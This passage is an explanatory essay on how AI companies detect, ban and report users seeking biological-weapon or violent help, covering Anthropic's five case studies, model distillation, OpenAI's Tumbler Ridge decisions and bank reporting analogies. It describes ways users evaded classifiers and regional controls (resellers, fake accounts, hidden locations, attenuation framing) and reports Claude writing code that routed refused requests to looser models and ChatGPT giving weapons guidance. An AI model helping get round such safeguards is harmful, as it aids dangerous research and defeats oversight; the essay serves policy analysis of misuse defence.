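An AI company could still neglect such a user for reasons largely unrelated to the user's subscription. Reviewing biology flags takes staff time and computing power and brings in no revenue. A missed attempt may not hurt the company unless someone traces an attack back to its model. Meta's safety teams had limited staff and computing power even though the company could see that fraud was widespread. The headline figures from OpenAI and Anthropic don't show how many biology flags people review, so outsiders can't tell whether their reviewers work under similar limits.

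## Biological research cases found on Claude

Anthropic's September 2026 threat report includes five case studies of how the company treats users whose research might contribute to a biological weapon. Its ban totals don't show this. As far as Anthropic knows, no company had published evidence like these case studies about its own platform before.

The people involved were working scientists, and Anthropic doesn't assert that they intended harm. It withholds their names, institutions and countries, partly because identifying them could put them in danger. In all five cases, users got around the controls that block access to Claude in countries Anthropic doesn't serve, such as China, Russia and Iran.

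### The five cases

In May 2026 the biology classifier blocked every exchange connected with a request for help with a grant application. The application proposed gain-of-function research on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that can cause months of severe pain. Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger property, and the scientists wanted to study changes that would help the virus spread and evade immune defences. Such research can lead to better vaccines or to a more dangerous virus. A system that judged only answers would have stopped once the exchanges were blocked. Investigators at Anthropic continued because the applicants appeared to be civilians but planned to do the work at a military research institute.

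The investigators traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where it isn't available. The platform disguised its location and used a zero data retention service, which hid what its customers were asking. But its developers also used Claude for their own work, through resellers and fake accounts outside that service. In that work, they described academic researchers as customers who were sensitive to refusals. Anthropic seems to have learned much of what it did from the developers' own use of Claude.

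Anthropic banned all the accounts it had linked to the platform, worked with partners to take down the networks that hid its location, and told government authorities and the other AI companies affected. The operator returned within days, and within weeks was developing the platform from ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities. The platform's customers still reached Claude through partners with zero data retention. The platform now sent biology requests to more permissive models, using code that Claude had largely written. Gounder (2026) notes in *Anthropic report* that Anthropic didn't name the other model or say whether it answered. The chikungunya research also continued after the classifier stopped the grant application, and Claude helped edit papers or reports about it.

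Also in May, Anthropic found a researcher who had exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments on how highly pathogenic bird flu adapts to mammals and causes severe disease. Bird flu has killed roughly half the people with confirmed infections but doesn't yet pass easily between people, so a strain that did would be extremely dangerous. Anthropic doesn't say what first drew its attention to the account. The researcher had a credible institutional background but disguised their location and used a privacy-focused email service with an automatically generated username.

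The researcher did all of this work on Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of Anthropic's weakest models. Anthropic says the researcher had to use them because its classifiers block such research on stronger models, and that they gave mostly clerical help with data analysis and study design. This is only a partial success, because the researcher still got weeks of help with a project that Anthropic considers dangerous. Anthropic also doesn't report that the researcher tried a stronger model and was blocked, so price or habit may partly explain the choice. If Anthropic has judged the weaker models correctly, though, the researcher missed out on most of the help that a newer model could have given.

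The next case was a grant application for work with live orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox and mpox, at a state-associated laboratory. Someone had created the account used to write it with a random email address shortly beforehand. The operator logged in through infrastructure shared with an account farm (a collection of accounts run in bulk) that Anthropic had already banned. The account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. One customer had Opus 5 draft the entire application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis, the experimental design and the statistical plan.

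The application's stated aim was to weaken the virus, so the classifier didn't block it. It proposed to identify genes the virus uses against immune defences and to confirm that the virus does less harm without them. Anthropic points out that the same knowledge would be just as useful to someone trying to preserve or strengthen the virus's ability to evade the immune system.

The remaining two cases concerned toxins, which can't spread from person to person. One researcher used Claude to build an atlas of venom toxins from many kinds of animals, then a system for designing improved versions. The stated aim was to find painkillers, antidepressants and other medicines, but the atlas also included starting points for molecules that paralyse. International assessments had raised concerns about work on this class of toxins in the researcher's country. Material the researcher shared with Claude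 showed that the work was part of a state-supported programme.

The other researcher redesigned a range of toxins by computer for a national research programme, again largely with medical aims, and wrote quarterly progress reports with Claude's help. The researcher told Claude to keep the reports' descriptions of a bacterial toxin and some viral proteins vague.

The classifier let most of the work on venoms and toxins through because Anthropic had designed it to keep novices from getting help with known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. These users were specialists working on new compounds that might become medicines. Anthropic banned them in May for evading its regional restrictions, so it didn't have to decide what the toxins were for.

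Claude Fable 5 has a broader biology classifier, which might block some of these requests. But Anthropic rewrote that classifier in August to allow more harmless work, and requests framed as drug discovery are the kind the rewrite was meant to allow. The company also continued to offer weaker models with looser safeguards, and it found the bird flu researcher on those models.

### What commercial signals added

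Each case included at least one sign that a fraud team would recognise:

| Research | What the biology classifier did | Commercial signals | Stated ground for the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya | Blocked the grant application | Resale, fake accounts, false location | None specified |
| Bird flu | Kept the work on weaker models, according to Anthropic | False location, anonymous email | None specified |
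| Orthopoxviruses | Didn't block the grant application | Resale, links to a banned account farm | None specified |
| Venoms | Let most of the work through | Evasion of regional restrictions | Regional restrictions |
| Toxin redesign | Let most of the work through | Evasion of regional restrictions | Regional restrictions |

These signals were most useful in cases where the biology classifier helped least. The orthopoxvirus application looked acceptable on its own, but the account behind it was new, anonymous and connected to accounts that Anthropic had already banned. Tools for catching resellers can therefore lead investigators to research that a biology classifier would not flag.

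However, a false location is weak evidence of a user's intentions. Anyone in a blocked country has to hide where they are to use Claude, even to write a school essay. Suppose 1,000 people in such a country use Claude and one of them is working on a weapon. All 1,000 hide their location, so the odds are still 999 to 1 against any given user being the one working on a weapon. Concealment is more informative if the user didn't need it to get access. The instruction to keep the toxin reports vague is one example, although a scientist might also do that to protect unpublished results.

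Regional restrictions also meant that a mistaken ban would do unusually little harm in these cases. Under the earlier rule, a company needs less evidence to act when a false alarm would do less harm. If an account is already breaking the rules on location, the company would ban it whatever its owner was doing, so a mistake about weapons adds almost no harm and the evidence needed falls close to zero. The five bans are therefore a poor guide to how much evidence Anthropic would want before cutting off a paying university laboratory in a country it serves.

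If the toxin researcher had worked at that university, used their real name and paid through the institution, the classifier would still have let the work through. Investigators would have had no reseller, shared infrastructure or false location to examine. A reviewer might have wondered about the vague progress reports, but only if something else had prompted them to open the account. Anthropic would then have had to decide whether the research broke its rules on weapons, a question the regional ban let it avoid.

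A group like Aum Shinrikyo could subscribe to Claude openly in Japan today, and its payments and location would look like those of any small company.

Anthropic also reviewed 30 days of activity associated with what it calls "adversarial state institutions" and found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some had notable dual-use potential. McPhillips's CNN story, *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, overstates this finding by describing all 35 as potentially concerning. Gounder points out that Anthropic didn't say how many had dual-use potential.

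Thirty-five projects are few enough for people to read closely. At two full working days per project, the month's search would take an investigator about 560 hours, less than a quarter of the time needed for the 10,009 flags in the earlier example. Starting with institutions of concern probably gives a much higher base rate than starting with every account. But the search can't find a person who works alone or whose employer seems harmless, or recover conversations that Anthropic never stored.

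### Model copying is easier to measure

The same threat report covers a form of commercial abuse that Anthropic can measure much better. Distillation means training one AI model on the answers of another, usually a stronger one. Developers often do this legitimately with their own models, but Anthropic says seven Chinese AI developers have done it covertly with Claude since February 2026, largely through fraudulent accounts. It gives these figures for five of them:

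| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

These are Anthropic's own attributions, and they leave out any copying it didn't detect. Moonshot declined to comment when CNN asked, according to McPhillips.

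Copying is easier to detect because it takes so many exchanges. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or about 125,000 an hour, from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. The orthopoxvirus application took one customer about an hour. Running thousands of accounts also gives investigators many chances to connect them. Anthropic looks for irregular activity in account metadata, then tries to trace a whole network to one organisation instead of banning its accounts one at a time.

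The purpose of commercial abuse is also clearer. Millions of requests that try to extract Claude's reasoning are hard to explain except as attempts to copy the model, and Anthropic attributes the campaigns to particular companies with high confidence. It couldn't reach as clear a conclusion about the purpose of a single orthopoxvirus project, even with the full application.

Anthropic has a direct financial reason to stop competitors from copying Claude, since they can acquire some of its abilities at a fraction of what those cost to develop. It has built classifiers to detect this copying and made Claude's reasoning harder to collect. When accounts show signs of resale or of use from a blocked country, its systems can also require users to prove their identity, and it bans those who don't. These checks could catch some scientists like those in the five cases, who showed the same signs. Spending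 on a commercial problem may therefore also help with biological misuse, but mainly among users who have to hide their identity or location.

According to Anthropic, copying Claude can create biological risks directly. It found that training on a stronger model's answers can help a model gain dangerous biological abilities even when few of the answers concern biology, and the new model doesn't inherit Claude's safeguards. This is plausible, and it gives Anthropic a public-safety reason to fight copying as well as a commercial one. But the threat report doesn't give the size of the effect, so it's hard to compare with the risk from scientists who use Claude directly.

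Bans ended neither the copying nor the chikungunya platform. After Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 accounts used by Alibaba, Alibaba moved its traffic to a second group of accounts. Anyone who resumes copying needs millions more answers and will probably become conspicuous again, whereas a biologist who returns after a ban may need only one account for an afternoon.

### What five chosen cases can show

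The cases are good evidence that scientists connected with state institutions use Claude for research on dangerous viruses and toxins, and that some of this research passes the biology classifier. Because the cases are selected examples, they can't show how common such use is.

The selection also leans towards one kind of user. Common Dreams quotes NBC News as reporting that in all five cases Anthropic suspected links to a government or military in a banned country, deliberate concealment of identity and location, or both. Worrying research may be concentrated among such users, or Anthropic may be better at finding it there, because blocked locations and resellers attract attention that a university in a permitted country doesn't.

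It isn't clear how many of the five cases Anthropic's own detection tools found. Its investigators find suspicious activity through those tools, enforcement staff, intelligence partners and public sources, according to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*. The chikungunya inquiry clearly began with a classifier, but some of the other four may have begun with an outside tip.

None of the biological cases involved Fable or the more restricted Mythos models. Their safeguards may have deterred such users. They apparently deterred Zhipu, which gave up trying to copy Fable's cybersecurity abilities and turned to models it thought had weaker protection. Someone may also have misused Fable for biology without Anthropic noticing.

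*Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI that could have supported* (Ortutay, 2026) notes that Anthropic published the report two days after one of its researchers announced his resignation over safety, and while it was preparing to sell shares to the public. It had reason to look vigilant. Anthropic also argues in the report for data retention and trusted access, and by September it had set up a biology access programme with the US government. But the report includes embarrassing details that Anthropic would probably have left out if it had wanted only to advertise its safeguards. The chikungunya operator returned within days, Claude wrote much of the code that helped the platform work around its refusals, and Opus 5 drafted the orthopoxvirus application from start to finish.

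### How outside experts read the cases

Experts disagree most about whether the scientists were working on weapons. Andrew Weber, a former Pentagon official who reviewed the report before publication, called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using advanced AI. His comment appeared in a New York Times story by Dustin Volz, which the Australian news site The Nightly republished. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who briefly led the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025 and also saw the report early, said it offered real-world evidence that bad actors were covertly using AI to improve their chances of building dangerous pathogens.

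Those statements go further than Anthropic's own. Jacob Klein, who leads its threat intelligence team, told the newspaper that the company didn't know whether anyone intended to turn the chikungunya research into a weapon. Anthropic says the cases aren't evidence that Claude is contributing to imminent biological threats.

Gregory Koblentz, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, told Gounder that it isn't possible to determine whether or how the research was connected to a weapons programme. The pathogens already cause disease in parts of the world, so there are good reasons to study them. The US military also pays for research on infections that might threaten its troops. Koblentz would want to know each scientist's publications, the institution's funding and affiliations, and any other evidence that the country has an active weapons programme. An AI company can look up some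 of this, but a user's conversations won't reliably provide it.

Koblentz accepts that evading Anthropic's controls could reflect a wish for secrecy, which can be a sign of a weapons programme. But scientists may also just want the best available tools for their careers. Another expert, who spoke to Gounder anonymously, thought the cases were compatible with legitimate researchers seeking help that colleagues in the United States and Europe already get. Legitimate research seems the more likely explanation for most such users, because most of the projects in the 30-day sweep were ordinary science.

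Intent is easier to see in some other weapons work. Anthropic also describes a group in northern Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software, test-fired a rocket, and came back within hours to find out why the test had failed. By contrast, a vaccine programme and a weapons programme could both study how a virus evades immunity at the same stage, and describe the project in almost the same words.

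A scientist's honest account of their work may not reveal its purpose. The Soviet weapons programme Biopreparat employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive science. Weber argues for keeping advanced models from researchers in Russia, China and North Korea because of those governments' weapons programmes, which he says are continuing, so his argument doesn't depend on what any one scientist intends. The argument is strong for the most dangerous projects, but the restriction would also exclude many biologists who will never contribute to a weapon, and it wouldn't stop a small group in a permitted country.

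Other reactions concerned who should make these decisions. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, credited Anthropic with catching the attempts and publishing them, but stressed that it had done both voluntarily. He told Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, that the public needs to know that someone is reviewing the most powerful models for serious national security risks. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Ortutay that AI companies are in an uncomfortable position because they have to make value judgments for all of society without democratic oversight.

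## Users banned but not reported to authorities

When Anthropic found the chikungunya platform, it closed accounts and told government authorities. Companies usually ban users without reporting them. OpenAI says most of its enforcement, including bans for violence, involves only the company and the user. In two episodes, OpenAI noticed alarming requests, closed the users' accounts, and did not tell the police.

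### Questions about poisons and biological weapons

On 25 July 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of people around the world had asked ChatGPT how to make biological weapons and poisons. The questions surged after OpenAI upgraded the chatbot in the summer of 2025, according to CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026). Some users got step-by-step guides that OpenAI employees thought a high school biology student could follow. Experts on biology and terrorism later reviewed the exchanges and judged some answers "deadly accurate". OpenAI suspended the accounts but reported none of the cases to the authorities, and no law required it to, as The Decoder notes.

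The Journal relied on current and former employees of AI companies, policy advisers and weapons researchers. Pearl (2026), in *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*, notes that the newspaper didn't fully explain how OpenAI detected these users, though it strongly implied that they were real customers rather than testers.

"Hundreds" is a poor estimate of how many people wanted a biological weapon. OpenAI told the Journal that most of the questions were about poisons, which can kill one person or a roomful but can't spread like a virus. Most of the users' intentions are also unknown. A novelist, a bored teenager and a murderer might all ask how a poison works, and closing their accounts doesn't reveal why they asked.

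In the cases where ChatGPT gave a usable answer, detection came too late to withhold it. A suspension could prevent follow-up questions, which matters if an attacker needs repeated help with troubleshooting, but the user could keep the instructions.

The Journal also reported that OpenAI had internally rated GPT-5 high-risk in summer 2025 because it could help people with limited education create biological hazards. Employees kept finding problematic answers after its release, but OpenAI lowered the rating that autumn. Executives had also told staff that models shouldn't refuse too often. Both decisions could have made dangerous answers more likely, though the company may have had good technical reasons for the new rating. Neither explains why OpenAI didn't report these users to the authorities, since it had already decided to ban them.

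OpenAI replied that it designs its models to decline harmful requests and that it can disrupt attempts to obtain harmful biological information. It said it refers queries to law enforcement when it considers them credible, real-world dangers. It presumably decided that none of these cases met that standard. That could have been right every time, but outsiders can't judge without seeing the conversations.

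### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

The other episode ended in a school shooting. It is the best-documented test of an AI company's rule for referring users to authorities, although it was not catastrophic misuse as defined earlier.

Over several days in June 2025, Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager from Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT. OpenAI's automated system flagged the account and sent it to human reviewers. About a dozen employees discussed whether to alert the Canadian police, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which summarises another Journal investigation. Some thought the messages pointed to real violence and urged senior managers to contact the police. Management decided that the activity did not show a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others", and OpenAI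 banned the account without alerting the police.

On 10 February 2026, according to police, Van Rootselaar killed her mother and stepbrother at home, then an educational assistant and five children at her former school, and then herself. She also wounded about 25 people.

OpenAI contacted the police after it learned of the attack. O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice president, told the Canadian government in a letter that month that the company discovered the attacker's second ChatGPT account after her name became public. OpenAI already had a system for recognising banned users who came back, the same kind that fraud teams depend on to stop card thieves, but it failed to connect her two accounts.

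The referral rule worked as written. The attack came eight months after the ban, so the risk in June 2025 was probably not imminent in the ordinary sense. O'Leary says that OpenAI would have referred the account to the police under its newer rules. That is an important concession, but the company made it knowing about the attack. The case became public because of the shooting, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how many other users wrote similar things, lost their accounts and never hurt anyone.

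It's also uncertain whether a referral would have prevented the attack, though British Columbia argues that it could have. The province sued OpenAI in September 2026, alleging that chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders overruled safety staff who wanted to contact the police (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting*). No court has tested these claims (Sharma, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). The province's attorney general says OpenAI refused to share the chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*).

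In December OpenAI asked the courts to dismiss this and related lawsuits. It said ChatGPT had refused Van Rootselaar's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). At least some of this apparently happened after the ban, because OpenAI also said she had complained about updates from autumn 2025.

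The 1,800 refusals are a reasonable defence of how the model behaved, but they reflect less well on the system around it, because so many refusals suggest a person who kept trying. A high count alone wouldn't justify calling the police, since many people who get a lot of refusals are probably writing violent fiction or testing the chatbot. But it would easily justify 15 minutes of a reviewer's time, especially if the provider could link the count to someone it had already banned for violence.

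### What a ban leaves undone

A ban limits the provider's part in any later harm. Unless the user returns, they can get no more help from the provider's model, and the provider's staff can close the case. But the user still has their plans and whatever they have already learned, and can still use other companies' models.

The provider also can't see what users do after it bans them. If it bans a card thief and the chargebacks stop, it has some evidence that the ban worked. But when it hears nothing more from a banned user who seemed to be planning violence, that person may have lost interest, moved to a competitor or started buying equipment. The provider can't tell these outcomes apart, so it can't learn much about which bans were enough.

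Keeping the account open under closer monitoring would preserve some of that information. OpenAI already applies stricter blocking and extra monitoring to risky accounts. Leaving the account open may be sensible in an ambiguous case, but it's hard to defend if the user is clearly seeking a weapon, because the safeguards might miss the next request. A provider could instead close the account and give what it knows to someone who can investigate.

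A company has less reason to report a user to the authorities than to ban them. With a ban it loses a subscription, while a referral takes up skilled staff time and may bring complaints about privacy or a false accusation. The people a referral might save are mostly strangers to the company. However, Tumbler Ridge showed that a ban doesn't end all of a company's exposure, because OpenAI's decision to close the account became evidence that it had noticed the danger.

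### Why "imminent" suits biology badly

A biological attack could take months to prepare, whereas a person with a gun may be able to attack the same day. Someone planning a biological attack may also ask an AI model most of their questions near the beginning.

Suppose someone spends four months planning an attack with a model's help and five months on laboratory work, then attacks in the tenth month. By the end of the third month, the provider has seen most of the planning, but the attack is still more than six months away, so a strict reading of "imminent" rules out a referral. In the tenth month the danger is imminent, but the person may have stopped asking questions weeks ago, and if the provider banned them in the third month, it has seen nothing since.

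A referral in the third month would be far more useful to investigators. They would have time to check whether the project is real, often discreetly, perhaps by speaking to the person's employer, and they could drop the matter without an arrest. When someone threatens a shooting, the police may have to act within hours on whatever the provider sends them.

A better rule for slow projects would base reporting on how credible the threat is, how much harm it could do, and whether waiting would make it harder to stop. A credible attempt to build a weapon would then qualify for reporting even if the attack was a year away.

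OpenAI may already apply something like this. In its reply to the Journal, as Pearl paraphrases it, the company referred to credible, real-world dangers and didn't mention imminence. In its 2025 statement on biology, it said only that it might notify the police in egregious cases. But in its fullest account of its referral policy, from April 2026, OpenAI still requires a risk that is both "imminent and credible". The flexibility OpenAI describes there helps when a user hasn't said when they will act. It is less clear what happens when a user's plans show that they won't be ready for months.

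### Referral rules since the shooting

OpenAI had begun loosening its rules before the attack. In the February letter, O'Leary said the company had worked with mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts several months earlier to refine its criteria and make them more flexible. The April policy adds that cases with signs of serious real-world harm get a deeper investigation, with structured criteria for assessing the risk. Only a limited number of cases reach that stage.

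O'Leary also promised the Canadian government that OpenAI would set up direct contacts with the country's police, get better at finding banned users who return, and periodically reassess the thresholds of its automated systems. In early March Ottawa also asked OpenAI to revisit messages it had flagged over the past year, and Altman told Evan Solomon, the minister for AI, that this was already under way, according to The Logic's *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*. By April, Canada's AI safety institute had access to all of OpenAI's protocols and was writing a report on them, according to Narcity's *AI safety institute looking at OpenAI protocols*. But in October OpenAI challenged an order from British Columbia's privacy commissioner to produce documents about the shooting, as The Canadian Press (2026) reported in *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order*.

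OpenAI announced on 30 October that it had made more than 200 referrals between July and September, or about two a day. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no figure for any earlier quarter and didn't say how many referrals led to arrests or charges. The total can't show whether the new criteria made much difference, or whether any of the cases involved biology. It does suggest that OpenAI had the capacity to refer several hundred users over a year, if it had thought the referrals were warranted.

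OpenAI also plans to let ChatGPT end conversations in which someone fixates on violence, and may pause the person's account if this keeps happening (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits*, 2026). These measures might have applied to Van Rootselaar, but they would be less likely to affect someone who asks calm technical questions about a virus and never mentions hurting anyone. The company has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027.

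Anthropic has published less about when it contacts the police. Its *Usage Policy* prohibits work on biological weapons, including changes that make a biological agent more lethal or easier to transmit. Anthropic may limit violators' use or end their access. Among the prohibitions that apply to every user, only the one on child safety includes a promise to report what the company finds.

In practice, Anthropic reports other threats too. Besides the chikungunya platform, it told police about two users within six weeks, one of whom had allegedly threatened its chief executive. Brinsa objects in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (2026) that Anthropic has published no threshold for either decision. Keeping the exact criteria secret makes them harder to evade, but a general standard like OpenAI's reveals little and lets outsiders ask whether the company followed it.

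Google's published rules on repeated or serious abuse, described earlier, set out when users and customers may lose access. When the company should report them to the police is a separate question.

Both OpenAI and Anthropic report child sexual abuse material on a much larger scale. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI sent 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearing house for such reports. Anthropic sent 15,079, about 84% of which came from matching files against known material, according to its *System Trust and Reporting*. Those matches require little judgement about what the user intended. A question about how a virus spreads can't be checked against known material in the same way, and it could be part of a crime or a homework assignment.

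### The case against reporting more users

A mistaken referral can do far more damage than a mistaken ban. OpenAI cited news of an arrest in Brazil as evidence that its referrals were disrupting violent plots. Over two months, the man, a 36-year-old farmer, had allegedly discussed plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which told the Brazilian authorities. According to the news report that Rijo summarises, the man spent 54 days in custody before he was released with an electronic bracelet and ordered to stay away from his son.

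His lawyer denies that he is guilty and says OpenAI gave investigators only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. The referral may have saved a child's life if the accusation is right, but if it's wrong, a man lost his freedom for nearly two months over a partial record of a conversation. Providers could reduce the risk of such a mistake by sending the full exchange, though this would also reveal more about the user.

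People also tell chatbots things they wouldn't tell anyone else. In October 2026 Florida police arrested a woman who had been using Claude as a "diary", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Reports Florida Woman's Claude 'Diary' Threat to Law Enforcement* (2026). Anthropic's reviewers had reported that she allegedly threatened to "shoot up" a sheriff's office and later mentioned acquiring a new gun. The mention of a gun makes the referral understandable, but angry or desperate people often describe violence they will never commit. Some may stop confiding in a chatbot if they think the police could read what they write, and they would then miss any suggestion that they get help.

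In BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*, Sharon Polsky, president of the Privacy and Access Council of Canada, questioned how far private companies "should be compelled to work on behalf of the state". The concern is stronger when a company scans everyone's conversations than when it reports an explicit threat it happened to find. It is also stronger in countries where the police might treat political dissent as a threat.

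More referrals could also push dangerous users towards models that nobody monitors. Pearl notes that people can remove the refusals from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run privately. Someone careful enough to plan a biological attack is likely to have heard that AI companies report their users, and might choose a weaker model to avoid being monitored. The weaker model would give them less help, but no provider would have a chance to notice them. The users who stayed and got reported would tend to be impulsive or distressed.

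All these problems are worse because real attempts are rare. In the earlier example of 10 million accounts, a second model narrowed the flags to about eight real attempts and 210 innocent users. Suppose the provider refers all of them, each mistaken referral does $10,000 of harm, and each attempt would cost society $1 million on average. The mistakes cost $2.1 million, so the referrals are worthwhile only if they stop more than about a quarter of the attempts. Investigators may not stop that many if they can't tell a weapons project from a vaccine project, or if they have too many weak reports to read, as happens with reports from banks.

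Much of this objection concerns sending weak cases straight to the police. Reviewers could first use the company's other evidence to clear most of the 210, and outside specialists could then look at the harder cases. Canadian officials and OpenAI reportedly discussed letting Canadian experts assess flagged conversations and decide whether the police should know, according to CIPPIC, a Canadian legal clinic. For biology, such a group would need people who can recognise ordinary virology, and it would have to read the private conversations of many innocent scientists, some of them about unpublished work.

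## Industries required to look for harm that costs them little

A bank that moves money for a drug cartel usually loses nothing, because it earns a fee and no customer complains. Governments require banks to look for money launderers because banks would otherwise have as little reason to do so as an AI company has to investigate a biologist who pays on time. US law also requires online platforms to report any child sexual abuse material they know about. Companies that make DNA to order screen for dangerous sequences mostly by choice, although Congress is considering a law to require screening.

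### Suspicious activity reports

Money laundering means moving money to hide its criminal origin. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, but launderers can adapt to a fixed rule. In 1996 the government added the suspicious activity report, which leaves more to the bank's judgement. A bank generally has to file one when it identifies a suspicious transaction of $5,000 or more. It sends the report to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury, which makes it available to the police. Takáts (2006) explains in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* that officials left "suspicious" vague on purpose, so that launderers couldn't learn the limits and banks had to keep up with new methods.

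Banks and other financial businesses filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal year 2023, according to FinCEN, up from fewer than 700,000 in 2004. Nobody knows how many were useful. GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) that police agencies usually don't track whether the reports help them, so FinCEN can't tell the banks whether their reports are useful.

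The Bank Policy Institute, an industry group, surveyed 19 banks about the reports they had filed in 2017. At the median bank, the police followed up on 4% of them. The true rate of use is probably higher, because investigators can search FinCEN's database without contacting the bank, and the group was arguing for lighter rules. But people told BuzzFeed News for its 2020 investigation of leaked reports that most are never read.

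Law enforcement agencies still want suspicious activity reports. When GAO examined a proposal to double the $5,000 reporting threshold, which would have cut the number of reports by 21% in 2018, the agencies objected that they would lose intelligence. A report that nobody reads when it is filed may become useful years later, when the same name comes up in another case.

A bank that reports a payment doesn't have to stop it. BuzzFeed News found that banks could flag a transaction, process it anyway and keep the fee, with little risk of prosecution. OpenAI, by contrast, banned the users who asked about poisons but didn't report them.

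### What TD Bank didn't monitor

In October 2024, the US arm of Canada's TD Bank pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money, and the bank agreed to pay more than $3 billion to the Justice Department, FinCEN and other regulators. The Justice Department said executives had refused for years to let budgets grow with the bank's profits and risks, a policy staff called the "flat cost paradigm". Between January 2018 and April 2024, the bank failed to monitor 92% of its transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion. Three laundering networks moved more than $670 million through its accounts.

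A more accurate detector would not have caught payments that TD never screened. The number of reports a bank files doesn't measure how much it leaves unscreened, since a bank can file thousands about the 8% it monitors. The US government could determine what TD had left out because it had the power to examine the bank's systems and internal documents. No outsider has comparable figures for how much of an AI company's traffic goes unmonitored, for instance on older models or under zero data retention.

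### How fines can produce too many reports

TD Bank was penalized for monitoring too little. Very large fines can also cause banks to report too much, and Takáts built a formal model of how this happens.

In the model, a bank handles a transfer that may be laundering. It can pay to examine the transfer, which gives it an imperfect signal, and then decides whether to report it. The bank can't convey everything it knows in a short form, so the government sees only whether there is a report. The government then decides how hard to investigate. If it later proves that an unreported transfer was laundering, it fines the bank. It never fines a bank for reporting an innocent customer.

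Suppose ten of every 1,000 transfers are laundering, and the bank's signal is right 90% of the time. The bank will flag 108 transfers, nine of which are laundering, and miss one laundering transfer. If it reports only the 108, about 8% of its reports will be correct. That gives investigators a much better starting point than transfers picked at random, of which 1% are laundering.

Suppose also that examining a transfer costs the bank $5, filing a report costs $50, and the government uncovers one in ten of the laundering transfers that the bank doesn't report. Examining all 1,000 transfers and filing 108 reports costs $10,400. Nine of the reported transfers are laundering, and the government would have uncovered a tenth of them, so the bank avoids an average of 0.9 fines. Examining and reporting transfers therefore saves the bank money only if the fine is above about $11,600.

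The fine can also be too high. A transfer that looks legitimate has a 1 in 892 chance of being laundering, and a 1 in 8,920 chance of leading to a fine if the bank doesn't report it. At $50 a report, reporting even these transfers is cheaper than risking the fine once the fine exceeds 8,920 × $50, or $446,000. The bank then reports all 1,000 transfers. Only 1% of its reports are correct, the same as for transfers picked at random, so investigators learn nothing from them. Prosecutions fall to the level they would have reached with no reports at all, even though the bank has paid for 1,000 of them.

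From this, Takáts draws the odd conclusion that fines should fall as the crime becomes more harmful. The government will investigate a more harmful crime harder, so a bank that misses a case is more likely to be fined. If the government uncovered two in ten unreported transfers instead of one, the upper limit for the fine in the example would drop to $223,000. A $300,000 fine, which worked well before, would then make the bank report everything.

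One remedy is a fee for each report. A $50 fee would double the cost of reporting and raise the upper limit to $892,000. The government could return the money to the industry as a whole. Takáts also suggests a period without fines for banks that have reported well.

The American evidence fits the model loosely. FinCEN's fines for failing to report rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. The number of reports from banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year before 2001 and by about 45,000 a year afterwards. Prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999, and in 2005 FinCEN warned that banks seemed to be filing reports whether or not they were suspicious. But prosecutions started to fall before FinCEN issued its first fine in 2002, although other fines were already rising. The attacks of September 2001 also gave federal investigators a lot of other work.

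In *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting*, Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019) found that Italian banks, by contrast, filed more reports after on-site inspections than before, particularly if the authorities then took some action. The increase wasn't limited to low-quality reports. In *Are Bankers “Crying Wolf”?*, dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues (2022) present a model in which a system that makes fewer mistakes may also deter fewer launderers.

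The Italian result is consistent with Takáts, who also expected moderate pressure to improve reporting. But inspections differ from fines for missed cases because inspectors can check whether a bank examines its payments properly, so the bank can satisfy them by doing better work. If the only penalty is for missing a case, the bank's safest response is to report more people.

### Matching known files

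*Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* (2024) explains that US platforms don't have to search for child sexual abuse material but must report it promptly once they become aware of it. Many platforms search for it anyway. Reports go to the CyberTipline, which the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children has run since 1998. The center's staff try to work out where the reported user is and send the report to the right police force.

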